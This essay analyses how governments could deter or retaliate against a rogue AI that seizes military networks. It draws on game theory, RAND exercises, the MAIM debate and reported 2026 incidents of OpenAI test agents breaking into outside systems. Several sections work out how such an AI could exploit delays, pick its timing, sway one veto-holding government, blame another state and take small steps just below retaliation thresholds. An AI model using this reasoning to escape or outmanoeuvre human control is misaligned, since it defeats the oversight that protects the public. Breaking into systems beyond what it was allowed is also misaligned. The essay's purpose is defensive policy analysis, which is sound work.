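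The figure of 99.97% assumes that governments don't leave the strike to each other. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this temptation as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a strike by any one government would spare each of them a loss of 20, but the one that strikes loses 10. A government on its own would certainly strike. If five such governments can't coordinate, each does equally well by striking or waiting when there is a 50% chance that none of the others will strike. This happens when each strikes about 16% of the time, which makes the chance of at least one strike only 58%. With two governments it would be 75%. Adding governments that can act alone may therefore make retaliation less likely.

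Some refusals by allies make a strike harder without preventing it. When the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, Britain let American bombers take off from its bases, but France and Spain refused to let them fly over. The bombers took a much longer route around Spain and through the Strait of Gibraltar. A forecaster that treated France's refusal as a veto would have wrongly predicted no strike.

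### Four steps, each of which takes time

To punish the AI, the governments have to detect the seizure, attribute it to the AI, agree on a response and carry it out. If the chances of success are 90% for detection, 80% for attribution, 33% for agreement and 90% for execution, the AI faces a 21% chance of retaliation.

Even a united alliance can take weeks over these steps. News of the attacks of 11 September 2001 spread within minutes. The next day, NATO's members agreed to treat them as an attack on all of them if they were found to have been directed from abroad. The members confirmed on 2 October that they had been, after American officials briefed them on the evidence, and the bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October. Al-Qaeda's leaders could use those 26 days to hide, but the country that sheltered them could still be attacked.

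An AI might be able to move almost all of its operations out of the data centre. Suppose it can do so at a steady rate over the ten days after it seizes the network. L, its loss from a strike, then falls by 9 a day from 90. If the strike came on the fourth day, the AI would lose 54, so it would hold back only if it put the chance of retaliation above 10/64, or 16%. The threshold is 27% for a strike on the seventh day and 53% for one on the ninth. The governments' 21% chance of retaliating would deter the AI if they could strike on the fourth day, but not if they needed a week.

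Delay is worse for a government that wants to stop the seizure than for one that wants to punish it, since the seizure may be over within hours. The AI can also choose when to start. If it can forecast how long each cabinet will argue, it can move during an election, or just after a change of government in the country with the most bombers. It can prolong the delay by making the seizure look like the work of another state.

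### What an opposition party reveals

The AI may not need special skill to see that a democracy is divided, because the country's politicians say so in public. Quincy Wright, in *A Study of War*, thought this made democracies bad at using threats. Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, argues that it can make their threats either less or more credible.

Schultz argues that opposition parties respond to threats of war with elections in mind. If a war looks likely to be unpopular or bring heavy losses, the opposition party gains by speaking against it, and the foreign opponent learns that the government might not follow through. Governments that expect this will bluff less, which Schultz calls the restraining effect. If the likely losses look small compared with what is at stake, the opposition supports the threat because it doesn't want to have opposed a successful war. Its support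 makes the threat more credible, because it is free to withhold that support and has little reason to help its rival bluff. Schultz calls this the confirmatory effect. In the formal model of his earlier paper, *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998), adding an opposition party that chooses its position strategically makes war less likely, because the party's choice reveals what the government is willing to do.

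Schultz tested the argument on about 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimated that becoming a democracy makes a state between a third and a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force. When democracies did start one, their targets were about 30% less likely to respond with military action. In 56 cases where states tried to protect an ally from attack, democracies tended to do better, especially when all the major opposition parties backed the threat.

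Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, reexamined the data sets most often used to study this question and found the evidence "surprisingly weak", with few successful threats by democracies. An opposition's support for a threat may also mean less than Schultz supposes. A party that cares about the national interest might back a threat it privately thinks is a bluff, because dissent would help the enemy get better terms.

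Which effect is stronger depends on how likely retaliation must be before the target holds back. Suppose one government in five would carry out its threat, and opposition parties support 90% of sincere threats and 20% of bluffs. Of 100 threats, they support 34, of which 18 are sincere, and oppose 66, of which 2 are sincere. A target that can't read governments for itself would put the chance of retaliation at 20% for every threat without the opposition. With it, the target puts the chance at 53% for supported threats and 3% for the others. If the target needs only a 10% chance to hold back, the opposition reduces the number of threats that work from 100 to 34. If it needs 50%, as the AI does when the network is worth 90 to it, the opposition raises the number from 0 to 34.

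An opposition's speech, like an audience cost, changes an accurate predictor's forecast only if it changes what the government will do. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, point out that an opposition can control resources a government needs, and so can limit its choices directly. The government that values the network at 20 would not retaliate if it would lose 30 by doing so, but it would if opposition support spread the blame for casualties and cut that loss to 18. The more resolved government, which values the network at 40, would back down if dissent raised its loss from 30 to 45.

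Not every dissenting party can stop a government from using force. Schultz includes the Suez crisis of 1956 among four British cases in which ministers thought opposition at home would make a threat of force hard to believe, yet Britain attacked Egypt that autumn.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Officials facing an AI might disagree about who the enemy is before they reach the question that divides Schultz's parties, which is whether to fight. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes a scenario that the American research organisation RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour exercise, participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security.

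In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have not communicated, and nobody knows their goals.

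In every run, the participants argued about who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to keep China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They saw that it would be very hard to do both. A mistake in the first week could therefore rule out the policy needed in the second.

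Two groups also couldn't agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others worried that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Participants also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, since private companies, some of them abroad, own many of them.

They did agree on some measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. For the future, they wanted faster ways to analyse an AI and trace an attack, tougher infrastructure with backups, and a response plan written in advance. They also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

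The participants asked for ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis. They also asked for ways to attack the rogue AI, from cutting off a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted to understand its motives better so that they could communicate with it. The AI in the opening case is easier to deter because the governments know that it needs the data centre.

Four short exercises can't show how a real cabinet would behave. By the authors' count, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and the rest were current or former officials. They were all advising one president, whereas several governments would have to settle the same questions with one another. The scenario also made the task much easier by giving participants the answer to the first question after a week.

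### Threats that would also hurt the governments

If the AI has spread beyond one data centre, the governments may need to make a much larger threat. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines three last resorts that the United States might conceivably use on its own and at short notice. He assesses only whether they would work against an AI that threatened humanity, not whether they would deter one. But his estimates of the damage they would cause also bear on whether governments would agree to use them.

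The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the continental United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may weaken it more. The pulse could also badly damage the power grids people depend on. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, it might recover sooner than its enemies.

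The United States could launch the weapons alone, but to do so safely it would first have to warn the other nuclear powers and be believed. Otherwise, they might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Shutting down the internet would also need help from abroad. One method is to target the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all twelve cooperated, most lookups might keep working for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and military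 operations.

The third option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. These would do less damage if they worked, but nobody has built them, and Vermeer warns that people might lose control of them too.

A more destructive threat can deter the AI less than a smaller one. Suppose the AI would lose 90 if its data centre were bombed, and five governments with vetoes are each 80% likely to agree to the bombing. The chance of a strike is 33%, well above the 10% needed to deter the AI. Now suppose the AI would lose 400 in a global shutdown, but the shutdown would do so much harm at home that each government is only 40% likely to agree. The chance needed to deter the AI falls to 10/410, or about 2.4%, but the chance that all five agree falls to 1%. The AI gains 5.8 on average by ignoring the larger threat.

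Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He thinks governments should coordinate before a crisis so that quick local and national responses are possible, and should put most of their effort into preventing crises.

### What two incidents in 2026 show about timing

In two incidents in summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computer systems outside the company. No government had warned the agents of any punishment, so the incidents did not test deterrence, but they do provide real dates for detection, attribution and response.

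OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other case, an agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It reached internal files and settings, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

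| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Discovery | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI records the breach by 12 August |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the breach on 16 July | OpenAI emails Services Australia on 10 September; the prime minister announces it on 24 September |
| Official response | A US senator opens an inquiry in September | Staff begin checking the report on 14 September; the government announces a taskforce and a forensic investigation on 24 September |

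OpenAI did not realize that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own until a week after they had finished. Axios's September article *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the attack. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover the Medicare case, which it found while reviewing old test and training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this delay to checking the facts. The public announcement came two weeks after the government was told.

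Some of the delay had ordinary causes. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which Services Australia's security staff checked once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian, Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

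These delays probably overstate how slow governments would be in a military crisis. The portal held statistics, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Officials would notice the loss of a military network much sooner. But OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and chose to share what it found. If an AI's makers no longer controlled it, it might leave no such records, and nobody would email officials to identify it.

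### Turning one government

The AI might also try to make the governments disagree more. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

When every government has a veto, the AI needs to persuade only one to use it. If the AI lowered one government's chance of agreeing from 80% to 20%, the chance of all five agreeing would fall from 33% to 8%, just below the AI's threshold. If three votes were enough, the chance of reaching them would fall only from 94% to 85%. If any government could act alone, the chance that at least one would act would hardly change.

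Persuading someone to give to charity is very different from persuading a cabinet not to defend itself, and ministers would distrust any argument they knew came from the AI. The AI would have a better chance if it could hide the source of its arguments, or if it persuaded voters to put pressure on the ministers. It might not have to lie. If the data centre is in a city, an accurate account of how many people an attack would kill could be enough to change the most reluctant government's mind.

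### Agreeing in advance

Governments could agree before a crisis on what counts as a seizure, what evidence is enough to blame the AI, and what they will then do. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) proposes a structured way for governments to make decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and participants in RAND's exercises also wanted a plan. If an agreement raised the chance of consent from 33% to 90%, and the chances for the other three steps stayed the same, the overall chance of retaliation would rise from 21% to 58%. Agreeing in advance would also save days of negotiation during the crisis.

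The AI would check whether such an agreement bound anyone. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary". Governments probably wouldn't have signed a treaty that left them less choice. A stricter agreement might also commit them to bombing the data centre on mistaken evidence, for instance after another state had framed the AI. If the triggers are exact, the AI knows how far it can go without a response, so small violations become safer for it. An agreement, like a pledge, also may not outlast the leaders who made it.

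The governments could instead authorise one of their number to act for all of them. This avoids the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone knows whose job it is, and it replaces five decisions with one. If that government is 80% likely to act, the chance of action is 80%, instead of the 33% chance that all five agree. But the AI then has to predict and persuade only one government. The other four would also have to accept that the AI's drones might hit their cities because of a decision they had no part in, so they may want a veto.

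Authorising all five governments to act separately would solve the first problem, since the AI would have to find all five unwilling. But it would also make a mistaken strike more likely. If each government had a 2% chance of bombing the data centre when the AI had done nothing, the chance that at least one would do so, and start the war, would be about 10%. If each had a veto instead, all five would have to make the same mistake at once, which is extremely unlikely if they judge the evidence independently. The 10% risk under separate authority would also raise the AI's threshold to about 19%, though the governments would still deter it easily.

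## Red lines and advances too small to answer

Suppose the governments settle their differences and announce that they will bomb the data centre if the AI seizes another military network. Their announcement draws a red line, a point beyond which a threatener says it will retaliate. The point at which they would actually strike may be different. For example, they might let the AI take a network that orders spare parts and strike only when it takes one that controls weapons.

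Governments have held back when their red lines were crossed, and have fought for places they had left outside their lines. In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line for him. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to approve a strike, then dropped the plan when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. In 1950 the United States fought for South Korea even though Acheson's defence perimeter had left it out.

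An opponent that can't predict what governments will do may have to rely on the red lines they announce. An AI that can predict them can ignore an announcement unless making it has changed what the governments would do, for instance because their leaders would now lose support at home if they let the AI cross the line. If the announcement hasn't changed what they would do, the AI works out where they would actually strike and advances to just short of that point.

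### Slices and faits accomplis

Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts both feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade, and before long the parents are worrying about how far out the child is swimming. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off pieces of their own party like slices of salami.

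Maass defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a gain taken quickly that the other side must accept or fight to reverse. The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, gives the example of an armed robber who wants a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, threaten to shoot unless he hands it over, or grab it and bet that he won't attack to get it back. The third option is a fait accompli.

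Someone who grabs a wallet doesn't need a credible threat to get it, though one may help them keep it. The owner now has to start a fight to get it back. Similarly, once the AI holds part of a network, the governments have to compel it to give that part back, which is usually harder than deterring a seizure.

Small gains are possible because every commitment has some threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where that is. Schelling points out that a country is unlikely to go to war the first time a few drunken foreign soldiers wander over its border. An AI might likewise advance in steps that would each be hard to call a seizure, first copying a network's traffic, then taking over a maintenance account, then delaying a few orders, and only much later controlling any drones.

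### Ten small steps

Suppose the AI can take over a network in ten steps, and the government loses 5 with each step. If the government retaliates, it loses 20 but recovers the most recent step and prevents all the later ones. A government that weighs each step alone never retaliates, because it would lose 20 to recover 5, and it ends up losing 50. If it instead counts all ten steps, it retaliates at the first one, because losing 20 then saves 50, and an AI that foresees this does not start.

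| Step the AI has just taken | What retaliating now would save | Does a government that looks ahead retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 35 | Yes |
| 6 | 25 | Yes |
| 7 | 20 | Does equally well either way |
| 8 | 15 | No |
| 10 | 5 | No |

Retaliation is most worthwhile at the first step, when the government has lost least, but that is also when it will find a strike hardest to explain to its voters. If it misses the first seven steps, perhaps because it mistakes them for software faults, it will have too little left to save for retaliation to be worthwhile.

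A government can also look ahead but not far enough. If it expects the AI to take two more steps and then stop, it compares a loss of 15 with the 20 it would lose by retaliating, and does nothing. If it makes the same mistake after every step, it loses 50, the same as a government that never looks ahead. It would retaliate only if it expected at least four more steps. Maass notes that states using salami tactics therefore have good reason to present their aims as limited and legitimate, which gives opponents of retaliation in the rival government an argument for their position. Hitler, for example, justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination.

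An AI that can predict governments' responses knows which kind of government it faces. Suppose each step is worth 1 to the AI, a strike is worth −90, and one government in five counts all ten steps together and would strike. If the AI couldn't tell the governments apart, it would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from starting, so it would leave them all alone. With prediction, it takes all ten steps against the four in five that wouldn't strike.

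Salami tactics also suit an accurate forecaster because small gains justify only very small risks. If the AI can gain 10 at once but lose 90, a 10% chance of retaliation deters it. If a step gains only 1 and could still lose 90, the step is worth taking only if the chance of retaliation is below 1/91, or about 1.1%. An ordinary opponent can rarely be sure that a small step carries less than a 1% risk of war, but a predictor sometimes could be.

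### When retaliation does not stop the next step

The ten-step example assumes that one strike ends the matter. In Maass's model, the rival accepts a fait accompli when

r > v(i + x),

where r is the cost of retaliating, i is what the rival has just lost, x is what it expects to lose to later steps, and v is the probability that retaliation will reverse the loss and prevent the later ones. Here r is 20, i is 5 and x is 45, so a government that looks ahead retaliates only if v is above 40%. At 30%, it would be paying 20 to save 15 on average.

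If every strike recovered one step and the AI then retook it, the government would lose 20 each time to regain something worth 5. A government that looked ahead would foresee a long series of strikes that achieved nothing, which would give it a reason to accept the AI's advances early.

Some of the AI's gains would be irreversible. For example, a government that retakes a command centre still can't make the AI forget the plans it has copied. Maass expects states to look for such gains, because a rival that can no longer restore the old situation can retaliate only to punish.

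Retaliation also does less to stop an AI that can predict it. A human opponent who had thought the government was weak might stop after a strike because they had learned otherwise, but an AI that foresaw the strike and went ahead anyway learns nothing from it. The strike can then prevent later steps only by destroying something the AI needs for them or by changing what the government will do next time.

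### Looking for the threshold

Suppose the government would strike at some step from the first to the tenth, each equally likely, and the AI would lose 90 times as much from a strike as it gains from one step. A 1.1% risk of a strike is then enough to deter it. An AI that doesn't know the threshold faces a 10% risk at the first step, so it never begins. An AI that can predict the threshold stops one step before it, gaining 4.5 steps on average without ever provoking a strike.

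The ignorant opponent would start to probe if the punishment were lighter. If it lost only 3 from a strike, each step would be worth taking as long as the chance of crossing the threshold stayed below 25%. After five safe steps, the chance at the sixth is 20%, so it takes that one too. After six, the chance at the seventh is 25%, so it expects no gain from another step and stops. An opponent that follows this plan crosses the threshold within six steps 60% of the time. The predictor still gains 4.5 steps on average and avoids every strike.

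A severe punishment therefore protects a government from an opponent that has to probe for the threshold, but not from one that can infer where it is. Similarly, a more damaging war did not protect irresolute states in the bargaining example.

Schelling described how human governments reduce the risk of probing. They stop a convoy or fly over a border and, if anyone resists, call it an accident or blame a subordinate. If nobody resists, they go further. This doesn't always work. He thought the Soviet Union had probed this way in Cuba for a long time without noticing that the United States would tolerate only so much.

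Probing also alerts the defender, because a government that finds the same aircraft over its border every week knows that someone is testing it. A predictor could skip the tests and take only the steps it wanted, so the government would have less warning of how far it meant to go.

### A century of small seizures

States have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by demanding it. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only thirteen cases in which a state obtained territory by a threat.

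In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 were aimed at places where the defender's line was unclear, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Islands were especially safe to take. By his 2018 count, states had tried to seize islands 36 times and provoked a war only once, when Argentina took the Falklands in 1982. No third country had fired a shot to defend the victim.

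The record does not show that a state can take any small territory it likes, because challengers chose targets whose owners they expected to give way. Other places may have been safe because seizing them would have meant war. Challengers also miscalculated. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an introduction to his book *Taking Territory* and its data on 175 attempted conquests from 1918 to 2024, credits him with showing that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. In 2018 Altman counted two occasions when nuclear powers had fought each other, both over small pieces of land: China and the Soviet Union on an island in the Ussuri river in 1969, and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.

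An AI that forecast better than those governments would presumably avoid many of their wars and find more places it could safely take. Territory differs from computer networks, however, because everyone can see that an island has been occupied and the victim can usually identify the occupier.

### Why intrusions rarely bring bombs

Most of the AI's steps would be cyber operations, which rival states have seldom answered with force. An analysis of these operations between 2000 and 2016, published by the Cato Institute, found few aggressive attacks aimed at a dramatic result. Attacks neither led to more attacks nor deterred them. Research described by the Council on Foreign Relations also found little evidence of escalation and attributed this partly to fear, since even quarrelsome states tend to behave responsibly when the consequences of not doing so would be terrible for them.

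In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) used simulations and surveys to study whether cyber operations push leaders towards military force. They concluded that cyber operations more often give leaders a way to avoid it. They also wrote the Cato analysis, so this study does not independently confirm it.

Public opinion may contribute to this restraint. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites a 2019 survey by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who found people less willing to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. States may also use cyber operations because they can deny them. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, by Sukin and Hedgecock, describes the general view that deniability helps states avoid accountability. The paper uses survey experiments to study how deniability affects American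 military cadets' willingness to respond with force.

Hacking has occasionally drawn a military response. In 2015 an American drone strike killed a hacker working for Islamic State, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas was using for cyber operations. The United States and Israel were already fighting these groups. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield (2020)* describes another way an intrusion might lead to the use of force. A state often has to break into a network well before it can attack it, and the victim can't easily tell these preparations from ordinary spying. During a crisis between the United States and China, the side that discovered such an intruder might use force because it feared an attack was coming.

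A government that found an AI inside its military networks might have the same fear. States also expect rivals to spy on them and are used to living with it, but they have no experience with an AI that spreads for its own purposes. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in summer 2026 prompted inquiries and no use of force, but nobody thought those agents were preparing for war. The cyber record therefore suggests that governments would tolerate the AI's early steps, but it offers little evidence about how they would respond to later ones.

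### Clear lines and vague ones

A clear line can make a government that weighs each step alone retaliate earlier. Suppose it publicly promises to retaliate at the third step, and its leader would lose 16 by breaking the promise. The total loss from backing down would then be 5 + 16 = 21, compared with 20 from retaliating. The government would retaliate, so the AI stops after two steps, and the government loses 10 instead of 50.

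This works only if everyone can see that the AI has taken the third step. If it can make the step look like part of the second, or like a fault, the leader can avoid the 16 by saying that nobody has crossed the line. The gray areas in Altman's data gave leaders the same excuse. He warns that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea", since a state that credibly deters an invasion may still fail to deter a land grab.

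A clear line also shows how much the threatener will tolerate. In 1958 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, avoided this problem over Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off mainland China. They announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether they judged it part of an attack on Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling agreed that uncertainty can deter as well as tempt. A country that can't honour every detail of its commitments may benefit from a reputation for occasionally reacting when it doesn't have to.

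A vague red line is very effective against an opponent that has to probe for it. The threshold could be any of the ten steps, and a 10% risk of a strike at the first is enough to stop an opponent that would lose 90. But if the government has privately decided to strike at the sixth step, or would certainly decide to when the time came, an AI that can predict this will take five steps and stop, even though the line remains hidden from everyone else.

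Vagueness can still deter a predictor if the government is really undecided and its decision will depend on events that have not yet happened, or if chance enters in some other way, such as which officer is on duty. Each small step is worth so little to the AI that even a small chance of a strike can deter it. A real 2% chance at every step would be enough, since that is above the 1.1% needed.

The same 2% chance could be disastrous if the government can't tell small seizures from ordinary faults. With 50 suspicious faults a year, it would have a 64% chance of bombing the data centre at least once that year over a fault the AI hadn't caused.

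### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The fullest recent argument about red lines and AI concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat targets a state rather than an AI, and the states have to guess at each other's intentions.

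*Refining MAIM*, which MIRI published as its author's view and not the institute's, argues that MAIM lacks a workable red line. A good red line would be clear, the threatener could monitor it, and nobody could do the forbidden thing without crossing it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. *Refining MAIM* argues that this is far too late, because the step from permitted work to a decisive advantage might be very short. AI also speeds up research gradually, so a state could approach full automation in small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

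Monitoring would be hard too. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training. A foreign government would know less. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but the essay calls this circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

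Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that automated research is a usable red line, because most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. More importantly, they argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to work. They think that if talks fail to settle where the line is, early, limited sabotage would show it.

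Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives arguments on both sides. A country could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so slowly that no single increase gave its rival a reason to intervene. But a threat may deter even without a precise red line. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country will shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

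The reply is more convincing when the opponent is a state than when it is a predictor. Hendrycks and Khoja's examples work because the opponent can't find out what the threatener will do. A rival that knew the president would never use nuclear weapons over a power cut would have one less reason to leave the grid alone. The generals' vagueness would still deter a predictor if the president hadn't decided and could go either way. A predictor would also learn little from early sabotage about where the line was, since it would already know.

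The worry about small advances applies more directly to a rogue AI, which would have the same reasons to avoid a sudden change. The remedy proposed in *Refining MAIM* also applies. It is to draw the line much earlier, around things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres.

### Making small steps costly

A government that won't give up 20 to recover 5 might give up 3. Suppose it can answer each step with a small penalty that recovers what the step took and leaves the AI 2 worse off than if it had done nothing. The government would lose 3 by imposing the penalty but recover 5, so it would impose it even without looking ahead, and an AI that predicts this leaves the network alone. Maass similarly advises governments to develop a range of responses that they would lose less by carrying out, including cyber operations and penalties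 against interests unrelated to the dispute.

Governments could use salami tactics themselves. Schelling notes that landlords who want a tenant out do better by shutting off the water and electricity than by dragging the tenant into the street. In June 1945, when French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against American wishes, Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. Governments could similarly reduce a data centre's electricity, cooling and spare parts a little for each step the AI took.

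A determined opponent can accept small penalties and carry on. Maass thinks President Putin probably expected sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and went ahead because he valued the peninsula more. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put the cost of sanctions at over $100 billion, and Russia still held Crimea. *Refining MAIM* describes a similar pattern in war games about AI, where the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them without stopping either. The AI could also hit back. If its drones did 10 of damage after every penalty, the government would lose 13 to recover 5 and would give up.

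Denial doesn't depend on what a government will do after an attack. Governments could separate networks physically, keep manual controls, and watch for intrusions closely enough to interrupt them. Maass prefers such measures because they leave the decision to escalate to the attacker. But they are expensive, and salami tactics target things the defender hardly values. If the AI could take 50 from any one of 40 networks, and protecting each network cost 2, the government would have to spend 80 to save 50. If it protected only half of them, the AI would choose one of the others.

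Altman favours tripwires, small forces that an attacker can't avoid hitting, like the Western troops in Berlin during the Cold War. A few operators at the controls of a network might do the same if the AI couldn't take the network without harming them, because that harm would turn a small step into a large one. Altman warns that placing a tripwire can provoke an opponent. Maass wants troops who can slow an attack, because a tripwire relies on the government's will to respond. An AI that can predict that response would know whether the operators' deaths would bring a strike.

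A government can instead set a limit on the AI's total gains, such as its fourth step or a certain amount of computing power, so that it doesn't have to decide whether to respond to each small advance. Striking at the fourth step would still save 35 and lose 20, so a government that looks ahead would want to carry out the threat. A threat to strike at the eighth step would not be credible, because striking then would save only 15 and still lose 20.

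Enforcing a limit on small advances requires counting them, which would be difficult if an AI spread its computing over thousands of hijacked machines. Even with a perfect count, a limit at the fourth advance lets the AI make three without punishment. If a new cabinet accepts those losses and restarts the count at zero, the AI can make three more.
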